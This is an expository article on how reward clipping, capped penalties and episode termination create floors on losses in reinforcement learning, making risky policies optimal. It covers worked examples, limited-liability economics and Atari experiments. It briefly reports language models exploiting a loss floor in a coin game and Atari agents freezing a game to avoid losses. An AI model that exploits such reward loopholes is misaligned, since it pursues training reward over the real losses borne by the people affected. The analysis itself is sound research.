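# Reward clipping and termination floors in reinforcement learning

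## Rewards, episodes and three kinds of limit on losses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent acts on an environment and receives a reward after each action, a number that might be positive for a point scored or a parcel delivered and negative for a collision. Training setups often limit how much reward the agent can lose. An engineer may reduce every large penalty to −1, give every crash the same fixed penalty regardless of severity, or stop the run at the moment of failure so that nothing after it counts. Each of these is a floor, a limit on how far an outcome can lower the agent's total reward in training, however much it harms the people affected.

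Some floors do no harm, and some make the agent more careful than it would otherwise be. Others make a dangerous action the agent's best option. Which of these happens depends mostly on arithmetic that requires only a few terms.

### States, policies and value

For a warehouse robot with one parcel to deliver, the state is its situation at a given moment, including where it stands and whether it still holds the parcel. The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists its five parts: the states, the actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

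Suppose the robot has two routes. The walkway is safe and takes five steps, with a reward of 1 on the fifth. The ramp takes one step and earns the same 1 at once, except that one time in a hundred the robot goes over the edge. A fall costs the warehouse 50 straight away in broken goods, and the wreck then blocks an aisle for the next 20 steps at a cost of 5 a step. (These are made-up numbers, in units where one delivery is worth 1.)

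The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.99, the walkway's return is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A safe trip down the ramp returns 1. A fall returns about −140, which is −50 followed by roughly another −90 for the blocked aisle. The value of a state or an action is the expected return from there onward under a given policy. So the walkway is worth about 0.96, and the ramp is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−140), or about −0.41. An agent that learns well from these rewards therefore takes the walkway.

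Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a run has no end and favours reaching goals soon. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. Harms are discounted at the same rate as rewards, so at γ = 0.99 a disaster 500 steps ahead has less than a hundredth of its full weight, even without a floor.

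### Episodes and what comes after the end

An episodic task splits the agent's experience into separate runs, and only the rewards within a run count toward its return. A continuing task has no final step. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives video games as the typical episodic case and inventory management as a continuing one, since nobody can reset a real supply chain. A continuing task may still include resets, for instance after a robot falls, but rewards after the reset also count toward the return.

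An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state. Murphy defines this as a state that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0 each time, so its value is zero. This convention lets one formula for the return cover both runs that stop and runs that go on for ever. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that it also covers runs that stop because the time is up.

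Many learning algorithms work by bootstrapping, which means that they move the estimated value of a state toward a target: the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When the next state is terminal, the algorithm counts its value as zero, so the target is the reward alone. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presents the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent whose pseudocode has a separate branch for this case.

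But the zero is a bookkeeping convention, so a wrecked robot that keeps blocking an aisle gets the same zero as one that has delivered its parcel and returned to its charger. Where the episode ends is also a choice, sometimes set by a software default. Castro reports that for Atari games with several lives, the libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3 end the episode by default when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue the episode.

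Pardo and colleagues describe a small problem in which the best policy depends on this convention. The agent starts in a state where it can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap with no exit, where it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. Episodes last a fixed number of steps. An agent that knows how much time is left does best by waiting until the last step and then jumping, because it collects the 1 and the episode ends before any penalty. If the penalties continued forever, the same jump would have a discounted return of 1 − 99 = −98 at γ = 0.99.

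### Where each limit acts

One line of algebra is enough to locate the floors. The return from step t onward satisfies

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁,

which is the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step on. Say that a disaster happens at step t.

Reward clipping limits the reward rₜ at every step by replacing it with the nearest number in a fixed range, usually −1 to 1. It does this whatever the reward was for, so the robot's −50 and each of its −5s all become −1. The purpose is to make learning stable. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to keep training errors on a similar scale, so that they could use one learning rate for games with very different scoring.

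A capped penalty limits only how much one kind of event can subtract from rₜ. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes research on self-driving cars in which a collision often receives a fixed penalty set by hand, and an alternative in which the penalty grows with the car's speed at impact. Under the fixed version, a scrape in a car park and a crash at motorway speed receive the same penalty. The cap need not be small (Wan and colleagues subtract 10 when a simulated walking robot falls and has to start again), and the penalty applies again each time the event recurs.

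Termination leaves rₜ unchanged and sets Gₜ₊₁ to zero, which removes all later rewards and losses. If losses would have followed, as with the wreck in the aisle, ending the episode sets a termination floor, a limit on how much can be lost. Ending the episode is a punishment if rewards would have followed. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to walk, kick and do backflips, ends the episode when a part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time. The rewards for matching the motion are all positive, so a character that falls loses whatever it would still have earned.

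Episodes are usually stopped early to keep unhelpful data out of training. In *DeepMimic*, characters flailing on the ground would otherwise fill most of the early training data, and much of the network's capacity would go into modelling hopeless situations. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce reference movements, also ends episodes early to avoid collecting data from states from which the animals can't recover.

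### How low a return can go

Clipping each step's reward also limits the return. If no reward is below −1, the lowest possible return comes from receiving −1 at every step forever, which gives −1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ). This is −100 at γ = 0.99 and −10 at γ = 0.9.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) used the same bound in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* to check Atari agents for errors. With rewards between −1 and 1, every true value had to lie between −100 and 100, so any estimate outside that range was wrong. An agent's estimates can leave the range for a while, and some did in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning, the basic form of the method behind DQN. The paper adds that the values an agent can realistically attain are typically much smaller than 100. The floor of −100 is just as remote, since an agent has to receive −1 on 69 steps in a row to get even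 halfway there.

Clipping therefore limits the penalty for a one-step catastrophe to 1 on that step, whether the robot has dropped a parcel or burnt down the warehouse. Further penalties can still accumulate if the episode continues and the reward function keeps penalizing the damage. Termination prevents these later penalties, so with both clipping and termination in force, the entire disaster reduces the agent's return by at most 1 plus the rewards it would still have earned.

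Here is how this works out for the robot. The walkway is worth 0.96 in every row.

| What training counts | Return after a fall | Value of the ramp | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses in full | −140.1 | −0.41 | walkway |
| Immediate charge for a fall capped at 10 | −100.1 | −0.01 | walkway |
| Every reward clipped to between −1 and 1 | −19.0 | 0.80 | walkway |
| Episode ends at the fall | −50 | 0.49 | walkway |
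| Episode ends at the fall, charge capped at 10 | −10 | 0.89 | walkway |
| Episode ends at the fall, rewards clipped | −1 | 0.98 | ramp |

No single floor makes the ramp better than the walkway here. Clipping comes closest, and with it the ramp is worse only because of the 20 steps of blocked aisle. If those steps are removed as well, the ramp is better by 0.02 parcels. If the robot falls one time in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, clipping is enough on its own. The ramp is then worth 0.86 with losses counted in full, which is still worse than the walkway, but 0.98 with clipped rewards.

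### What makes a policy reckless

An agent that takes the ramp in the last row of the table has found the best policy for the rewards it gets, but those rewards don't count the warehouse's losses in full. Here, a reckless policy is one that is optimal for the limited losses in training but worse than a cautious policy when losses count in full.

Under this definition, taking a risk is not in itself an error. If the warehouse's total loss from a fall really were 2, the ramp would be worth 0.97 and the robot should take it. The last-second jump into the trap is sensible in a game that really ends there. Wan and colleagues similarly note that a robot learning to walk may earn more overall if it sometimes falls and starts again than if it does whatever it takes to avoid falling. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the owner loses from a fall. A floor biases this judgement towards the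 gamble because of convexity: it trims only the gamble's bad end and leaves a safe bet unchanged.

The two sets of accounts can differ greatly. Driving is a good example because human crash rates provide a benchmark. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) took several published reward functions and estimated the indifference point for each, which is the number of kilometres per collision at which driving is as good as safely refusing to move.

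Even under the most risk-averse of those reward functions, driving scores higher than standing still for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States are estimated to. At that crash rate, one collision counts for less in training than the reward for the short stretch of road before it. The human crash figures are rough, and the comparison shows which behaviour the functions reward more, not how any trained car drove.

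## Why a limit on losses makes gambles worth taking

Suppose an agent has to choose once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 3 nine times out of ten and −100 one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−100) = −7.3. An agent that maximizes its expected reward chooses the safe action.

If every loss is limited to −1 and gains are left unchanged, the safe action still gives a reward of 1, but the risky one now averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6, so the same agent gambles. It is still correctly maximizing its average reward, with no added preference for risk. The limit shrinks a loss that happens a tenth of the time by 99, which raises the risky action's average by 9.9, more than the 8.3 by which it trailed the safe action.

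### The general argument

Write X for what an action pays when losses count in full, and −L for the floor. The agent receives max(X, −L), whichever of the two is larger. On a graph against X, this payoff is flat at −L until X reaches the floor, and from there it rises one for one. A function with this upward bend is convex: a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality is the general result that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For a floor the proof takes three lines, with E[·] standing for the expected value:

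1. max(X, −L) is never less than X, so E[max(X, −L)] ≥ E[X].
2. max(X, −L) is never less than −L, so E[max(X, −L)] ≥ −L.
3. Therefore E[max(X, −L)] ≥ max(E[X], −L).

The left side of the last line is the gamble's value to the agent, and the right side is the value of a sure payment equal to the gamble's true average. Under a floor, the gamble is therefore worth at least as much to the agent as the sure payment, and strictly more whenever some of its outcomes lie above the floor and some below.

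Adding a fair side bet to any payoff also either raises the agent's expected reward or leaves it unchanged. With the floor at −1, a sure payment of 0 is worth 0, and so is a coin toss to win or lose 1, because the loss doesn't go below the floor. A toss for 2 is worth 0.5, a toss for 10 is worth 4.5, and a toss for 100 is worth 49.5, although each of these bets has a mean of zero before the floor is applied.

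There is also an exact formula for the size of the effect:

E[max(X, −L)] = E[X] + (the expected loss beyond L).

We call that last quantity the forgiven loss. In the example it is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9. An agent under a floor ranks its actions by true mean plus forgiven loss, so it switches to the gamble when the gamble's extra forgiven loss is larger than its shortfall in true mean.

### When the floor changes nothing

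If no available action can reach the floor, no loss is forgiven and the agent chooses as it would without the floor. In the example, a floor at −100 or below has no effect. A floor at −50 raises the gamble's value from −7.3 to −2.3, but the safe action is still better, as it is for any floor below −17.

The floor also doesn't change which action is best when every action has the same forgiven loss. Suppose two actions pay 1 and 2, but each has a 5% chance of paying −100 instead. With the floor at −1, the forgiven loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 for both, so the action that pays 2 is better with or without the floor.

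Even when two actions are equally likely to hit the floor, the floor can distort the choice between them. Suppose each fails one time in ten, one with a loss of 5 and the other with a loss of 100. Both failures count as −1, so the agent will choose the action with the larger loss if its reward for success is slightly higher. If every outcome of every action lies below the floor, they all give a reward of −L, and the agent has no reason to gamble or to limit the damage.

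### An upper limit pushes the other way

Reward clipping usually limits rewards from above as well as below. An upper limit U changes the payoff to min(X, U), which is concave in X, so the proof above holds with every inequality reversed. Because a gamble loses the part of any prize above U, it is worth no more than receiving its average for certain.

With limits at −1 and 1, the risky action in the example has an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. This is less than the certain reward of 1, so the agent chooses the safe action. The lower limit still adds 9.9 to the gamble's average, but the upper limit subtracts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, just enough to reverse the choice.

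The agent avoids the gamble only because clipping reduces the prize of 3 to 1, which is no more than the safe action pays. The disaster still counts as −1. The agent would also turn down a gamble that pays 3 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, even though its true mean is 2.6, because the two gambles are identical after clipping. If the safe action paid 0.5 instead of 1, the agent would take the original gamble, which has a mean of 0.8 after clipping but a true mean of −7.3.

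The timing of rewards matters just as much, because clipping acts on each reward separately and not on their sum. Suppose the prize of 3 arrives as three rewards of 1 on successive steps. None of them is above the upper limit, so the gamble is worth 2.6 again and the agent takes it. (Discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers this to 2.57.) If the disaster arrives as twenty rewards of −5, clipping changes each to −1, for a total of −20, and the value of the gamble falls to 0.7. If it arrives as a hundred rewards of −1, clipping doesn't reduce the loss.

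| What the agent receives | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in full | 1 | −7.3 | safe |
| Losses cut at −1 | 1 | 2.6 | risky |
| Gains cut at 1 | 1 | −9.1 | safe |
| Both cut | 1 | 0.8 | safe |
| Both cut, prize arrives as three rewards of 1 | 1 | 2.6 | risky |
| Both cut, prize as three rewards of 1, loss as twenty rewards of −5 | 1 | 0.7 | safe |

A lower limit favours risk, while an upper limit favours caution. The net effect depends on how far each individual reward falls outside the limits. Clipping is dangerous in a task where gains arrive in small amounts and losses arrive all at once, because only the lower limit then takes effect. It is almost as dangerous when every route leads to the same prize. The warehouse robot earned 1 for a delivery by either route, so the upper limit did not reduce the reward for taking the ramp.

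### Why an agent near its floor gambles most

A floor can also apply to a running total, such as a budget that stops the process when it reaches zero. The distance to the floor changes as the agent wins and loses. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agent has a budget b, and any loss greater than b counts as a loss of b, so a reward R becomes max(R, −b). They call this limited liability, the term for the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in.

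One example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so its mean payoff is zero and a player without a floor on losses would always choose silver. But a player with one round left and a budget of b dollars, where b is at most 10, can lose only b, so the golden coin's expected payoff is 5 − b/2. That is $4.50 with a budget of $1 and $3 with a budget of $4. At $8 the two coins are worth the same, and above that silver is better. The player with the smallest budget gains the most from gambling because they have the least to lose.

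The calculation changes if there are more rounds to play, because a ruined player also forfeits those. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore split the value of a position into the expected reward on the current step, with losses limited by the budget, and the value of all later steps, which the agent collects only if it survives. The first part favours gambles, while the second favours caution.

With $1 and three rounds to go, limited liability still makes the golden coin the better start. A player who opens with it and plays well afterwards finishes with $6.88 on average, against $6.50 for one who opens with silver. With ten rounds to go, silver is the better start. Playing silver every round ends at $11. A player who opens with gold has an even chance of ruin or of reaching $11 with nine rounds left, and safe play from there ends at $20. The average is therefore only $10.

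The paper proves general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget maximizes expected reward, since the floor is out of reach. An agent with a small budget and little time left chooses by the good outcomes and ignores how bad the bad ones are. An agent with a small budget and a long future tends instead to give up reward to avoid termination. Being close to the floor therefore makes an agent reckless only if it has little future reward to lose.

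Increasing a penalty has no effect once it exceeds what the agent can lose. The paper illustrates this with an AI assistant whose user leaves when their goodwill runs out. A moderate answer gains 10 units of goodwill with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5. But when the assistant has one exchange left and only 10 units of goodwill, the mean is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. Raising the detailed answer's possible loss from 100 to 1,000 changes neither mean, because the assistant can lose only 10. Raising the reward for an alternative that can't produce the bad reaction, such as asking the user for more detail, does work.

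The paper also reports how five language models current in early 2025 played the coin game. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With $1 and three rounds, all three opened with the golden coin when allowed to reason first, but chose silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver in the three-round game, and all five chose silver in the ten-round game.

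This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak, and the paper presents it as an illustration without statistical weight. Under the prompt's rules, a losing player must pay $10, and play stops when the money runs out. The rules didn't specify who covers the missing $9, and o3's answer assumed that nobody does. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written working counted a loss as the full $10 even in the last round, so it chose silver without including a limit on losses in its calculation. These models were also reading the rules of a game, so their answers show that a system can spot a floor and exploit it, but they don't show what happens to an agent that spends its whole training under one.

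### Bankrupt injurers and failing firms

Economists found the same incentive in people and companies that can't pay for the harm they do. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, credits the first analyses to Summers in 1983, Landes and Posner in 1984 and Shavell in 1986. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who faces liability for a $100,000 accident and will treat it exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

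In the underlying model, x is the cost of the care an injurer takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, ℓ is the harm and y is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for every accident but has assets below ℓ instead minimizes x + p(x)y, where the injurer's assets replace the harm.

Suppose a precaution costs $4,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But an injurer with $30,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves the injurer only $1,500 on average, and the injurer doesn't take it. Shavell proves that injurers with low enough assets take no care, and that above that level care increases with assets.

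The analysis also compares strict liability, under which the injurer pays for every accident, with the negligence rule, under which an injurer who took proper care pays nothing. Suppose an injurer has $50,000 and the $4,000 precaution counts as proper care. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the injurer $2,500 in expected payments and isn't worth buying. Under the negligence rule, it saves the full $5,000 because a careful injurer owes nothing, so the injurer buys it. The floor on losses is the same in both cases, but the negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care because liability depends on the precaution as well as the accident.

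A floor on losses can encourage risk-taking even when the decision-maker dislikes risk. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997), in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, study a risk-averse firm deciding how much to invest in a risky project. They find that the firm always takes more risk with limited liability than with full liability. When the firm's value is below a certain positive level, it will "bet for resurrection", which means investing as much as it can. An earlier version, *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability*, also reports that extra equity doesn't necessarily reduce the firm's optimal level of risk.

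The coin game gives a feel for why. A common way to model someone who dislikes risk is to let satisfaction grow with the square root of wealth, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In the last round, such a player takes the golden coin with any budget below $2. For a player who is neutral towards risk the figure was $8. Aversion to risk shrinks the region where gambling pays, but a player with $1 still gambles. Standard reinforcement learning agents maximize expected return and have no such aversion to begin with, so nothing in their objective works against the floor. (Risk-sensitive objectives such as CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes, are an attempt to add it.)

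### Where the comparison with debtors fails

A court can't collect more money than an injurer has, so the law has to work around that limit. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, considers two ways to do so. Requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets may shut out those with little money whose activity would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance improves incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but tends to weaken them when insurers can't.

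The designer of a trained agent chooses the limit on its losses, and that limit need not represent any debt. A designer who clips a reward of −100 to −1 can later restore the full penalty, and the agent needs no assets for this. The obstacle is technical, since clipping is there to keep learning stable. The agent also has less information than the injurer. The injurer in the model knows that the accident would do $100,000 of harm but has no financial reason to care about most of it. An agent that learns only from clipped rewards receives −1 and cannot tell from those rewards that the original penalty was larger.

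Bankruptcy limits losses over a lifetime, while reward clipping limits them one step at a time. Receiving −1 on one step does not bring an agent any closer to the clipping limit on the next. The agent is close to the limit when even the careful action earns a low reward. If a robot is stuck against a wall and receives −1 on every step for the contact, no action can lower its reward on that step any further, so pushing through the wall is the better choice if it has any chance of freeing the robot.

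## Reward clipping in Atari agents

Much of the evidence on reward clipping comes from Atari 2600 games, because researchers have trained agents on them both with and without clipping. Professional designers wrote the scoring for human players, so it is easy to compare what an agent learned to maximize with the game's score.

### What DQN did to the score

The reward at each step of an Atari game is the change in the score. When Mnih and colleagues trained the first DQN on seven games in 2013, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They did this only during training and tested the agents on the real score. Later versions clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Both rules give the same result in Atari, where scores change in whole numbers. In a task with a reward of 0.2, the older rule would change it to 1, while the newer one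 would leave it unchanged.

Clipping was meant to let agents use one step size for every game. The step size sets how much a neural network adjusts its weights in response to an error of a given size. In Pong no reward exceeds 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) worked out that when the values a network has to predict double in size, the adjustments to its lower layers quadruple. Values 1,600 times larger would make those adjustments about 2.5 million times larger, so no single step size suits both games.

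Clipping removes most of this difference, but the agent then maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet and a ghost both count as 1, so two pellets are worth more to the agent than the most valuable ghost. Mnih and colleagues warned in 2013 that this could hurt performance. Castro describes it as a loss of information, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, although they may come from very different situations.

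The 2015 version of DQN also clips the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate, to between −1 and 1. The gamble from the previous section pays 3 nine times out of ten and −100 otherwise. If the agent receives those rewards in full, the error pulls the estimate v up towards 3 nine times out of ten. One time in ten it pulls the estimate down, but by no more than an error of −1 would. The two effects balance when 0.9 × (3 − v) = 0.1 × 1, which gives v = 2.89, whereas the true mean is −7.3. Removing reward clipping but keeping error clipping therefore restores very little of a rare loss's effect on the estimate.

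### Double DQN with the clipping removed

van Hasselt and colleagues removed both limits and replaced them with a method called Pop-Art. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and it trains the network on the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ instead of the raw target Y. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ gives the value in points.

The values of μ and σ keep changing, and each change would shift all the network's predictions at once. Pop-Art cancels the shift by rescaling the last layer. A weight w becomes wσ/σ′ and the offset b becomes (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where σ′ and μ′ are the new values. If σ grows from 2 to 20 while μ stays at 0, the last layer's weights and offset shrink to a tenth of their size, and every prediction, measured in points, stays the same.

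In the experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate values, on 57 games in three ways: with clipping, without clipping, and without clipping but with Pop-Art. They first measured the size of the gradient, which sets each adjustment to the network, and took its median over training in each game. Across 95% of the games, these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, so any step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. The medians spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art, where they ranged from roughly 1 to 20.

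Van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents for 200 million frames, then tested the best agent for each game on 100 episodes. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was 0.4% in Pop-Art's favor and the mean difference was 34% in its favor.

The mean is hard to interpret. Under the paper's scaling formula, the raw scores in its table for Video Pinball alone lower the mean by more than 300 percentage points, so the published mean must come from a different treatment of that game. The median is the better guide and suggests that removing clipping made little difference overall.

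With Pop-Art, the score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede and from 14,841 to 56,218 in Gopher. It fell from 309,942 to 56,287 in Video Pinball and from 60,142 to 589 in Star Gunner.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent got the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964, compared with 2,711 for the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent did better, scoring 8,339 to the Pop-Art agent's 4,870. The Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which van Hasselt and colleagues call the safer strategy. They attribute part of the result to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents optimize only for rewards in the next dozen or so seconds.

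The effect in Time Pilot comes from the upper limit, because clipping removed the mothership's large prize. It is not evidence that clipping makes agents careful about losses. The lower limit only matters in games where the agent can lose points.

### Games in which the agent can lose points

In most Atari games the score only goes up, and a player who loses a life keeps the points already earned and forfeits only future ones (some libraries also end the training episode when a life is lost). A rough way to find exceptions is to look for games where random play ends with a negative score, which happens in eight of the 57 games. Six of these are contests such as Pong and Tennis, where the opponent's points reduce the agent's score by small amounts. The other two are Pitfall and Skiing. This method misses games like Boxing, where a random player loses points but gains about as many.

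| Game | Random play | Human tester | Double DQN, clipped | Double DQN, Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.3 | −22.8 | 12.1 |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | −5.5 | −11.5 |
| Pitfall | −229.4 | 6,463.7 | −29.9 | −2.6 |
| Skiing | −17,098.1 | −4,336.9 | −9,021.8 | −13,585.1 |

A score difference in a single row of the table may not be due to reward clipping. In Tennis, each point counts as 1, so reward clipping changes nothing, but the two agents are still 35 points apart. The cause must be something else, such as the error clipping, the normalization or luck in training. The clipped scores in the table also come from an earlier paper.

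Clipping makes an agent too cautious in Pitfall. *Go-Explore* (2019), which presents a method for games with very rare rewards, reports that Pitfall's treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points, while a loss can be as small as 1. Clipping makes the two equal in size. Suppose a move loses 1 point and has one chance in 1,000 of leading to a 4,000-point treasure. On average, the move gains 3 points without clipping and loses about 1 with it. Because learning with clipped rewards was nearly impossible, Go-Explore instead multiplied all rewards by 0.001, which keeps their proportions.

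Restoring the proportions between rewards is not enough by itself, since the Pop-Art agent also scored near zero. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) got similar scores from two agents trained without the usual clipping. PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, scored −10.4, and DNA, a variant of PPO with separate networks for the policy and the values, scored −0.7. An agent that never finds a treasure learns only about losses, whatever the scale of the rewards, whereas Go-Explore's agent had a recorded run to learn from.

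In **Skiing**, clipping makes a reckless policy optimal. The player skis downhill against the clock and has to pass through gates. Each missed gate carries a five-second penalty, according to the game description in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The agent receives a small negative reward at every step for the time elapsed. The penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the game, according to the thesis *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022).

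In Skiing, the score counts hundredths of a second. An agent that acts on every fourth frame, at 60 frames a second, takes 15 steps a second, so it loses six or seven points per step. Clipping reduces that loss to 1. Missing ten gates adds a penalty of 50 seconds, or 5,000 points, which clipping also reduces to 1. The clipped rewards therefore penalize missing ten gates as much as finishing one step, or a fifteenth of a second, later. Steering through the gates takes longer than that, so the best policy for the clipped rewards is to ignore the gates and take the fastest line to the finish.

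*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) states that Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines several improvements to DQN, can't learn Skiing because it clips rewards. The paper's agent, C-DQN, beat Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 agent for the full set of 57 games, on Skiing with less than 0.1% of the computation. C-DQN's score was the best known for Skiing at the time.

But Pop-Art, which also left rewards unclipped, scored worse on Skiing than the clipped agent. Discounting is a likely reason. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a penalty that far ahead is discounted to almost nothing. Missing a gate at the top of the slope changes the value by only about 3 points out of about 660, which a network can easily miss. The agent needs both the full penalty and a discount factor high enough for the penalty to matter early in the run.

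Some researchers have since replaced the reward altogether. *HackAtari* (2024), a toolkit for modifying Atari games, reports that an agent trained on the standard reward can't play Skiing at all. One of its replacement rewards gives 100 for each gate the skier passes and nothing otherwise. This reward would still work with clipping, because it is the same for every gate and comes immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the standard reward malformed and sparse. Its agents train on a reward based on speed and orientation, with a bonus of 100,000 whenever the score changes, but the final tests use the original reward.

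### Replacements that keep losses in proportion

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change how an agent ranks gambles, because each gamble's average reward is multiplied by that number too. Go-Explore preserves the ranking this way, with a factor of 0.001. Pop-Art also preserves it, because it reverses its own scaling before outputting a value. Unlike clipping, both methods preserve the size of a loss relative to other rewards.

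A small test by van Hasselt and colleagues, which had no agent, bears on whether a network can learn from a loss that is both huge and rare. A network had to output the values of binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training needed such a small step size to stay stable on the large examples that the network hardly improved between them. Normalization without the correction to the last layer learned faster, but each large number spoiled the predictions for the small ones. Pop-Art did much better than either. It is stable because it updates its running statistics before the network, so the normalized target can't exceed a known bound (about 100 at one typical setting). This bound limits the normalized error that the network trains on without changing the size of the loss in points.

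Aitchison and Sweetser divided rewards by a running estimate of how much the returns vary, and found that clipping had no advantage over this for PPO or DNA. However, their code also clips the normalized rewards to between −5 and 5. They report that rewards very rarely reached this limit, which suggests it matters little for Atari scores, but a disastrous loss would reach it. If returns typically vary by about 2, a loss of 100 becomes −50 after normalization and −5 after clipping, which is the same reward the agent would receive for a loss of 10.

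Aitchison and Sweetser also report that their agents sometimes avoided losses by repeating one action until the game froze and the time ran out. They suggest that an agent might do this when it wrongly estimates that playing on would give a slightly negative score, because discounting makes a later loss count for less. They added a small penalty for repeating an action more than 100 times.

### Replacements that bend the scale

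Other methods compress large values with a curve. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, introduced one of these for DQN-style agents. de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it in place of clipping in another algorithm, A3C. The curve is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

with ε = 0.01 in the A3C experiments. The network learns values on the compressed scale. To build a target, the algorithm converts the next state's value back into points, adds the reward, and compresses the result: h(r + γh⁻¹(V)), where V is the network's compressed value for the next state.

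Unlike clipping, h has no floor. A loss of 100 becomes −10.05 and a loss of 10,000 becomes −199, so a larger loss always counts for more. But each extra point of loss adds less than the one before, and at −100 an extra point adds about an eighth as much as the first. The curve is therefore convex for losses, which by the argument in the previous section leads the agent to favour gambles among them. Suppose the agent must choose between a certain loss of 10 and a 10% chance of losing 150. The gamble is worse on average, with a mean of −15, but after compression it averages −1.28 and the certain loss is −2.42, so the agent gambles. For gains the curve is concave, so the agent undervalues risky gains.

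This bias appears only when outcomes are random. The network then averages the compressed outcomes, and converting that average back into points doesn't give the true mean. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) describes the learned value as, roughly, a squashed estimate of the expected return. If an action always has the same result, h and its inverse cancel and the value is exact.

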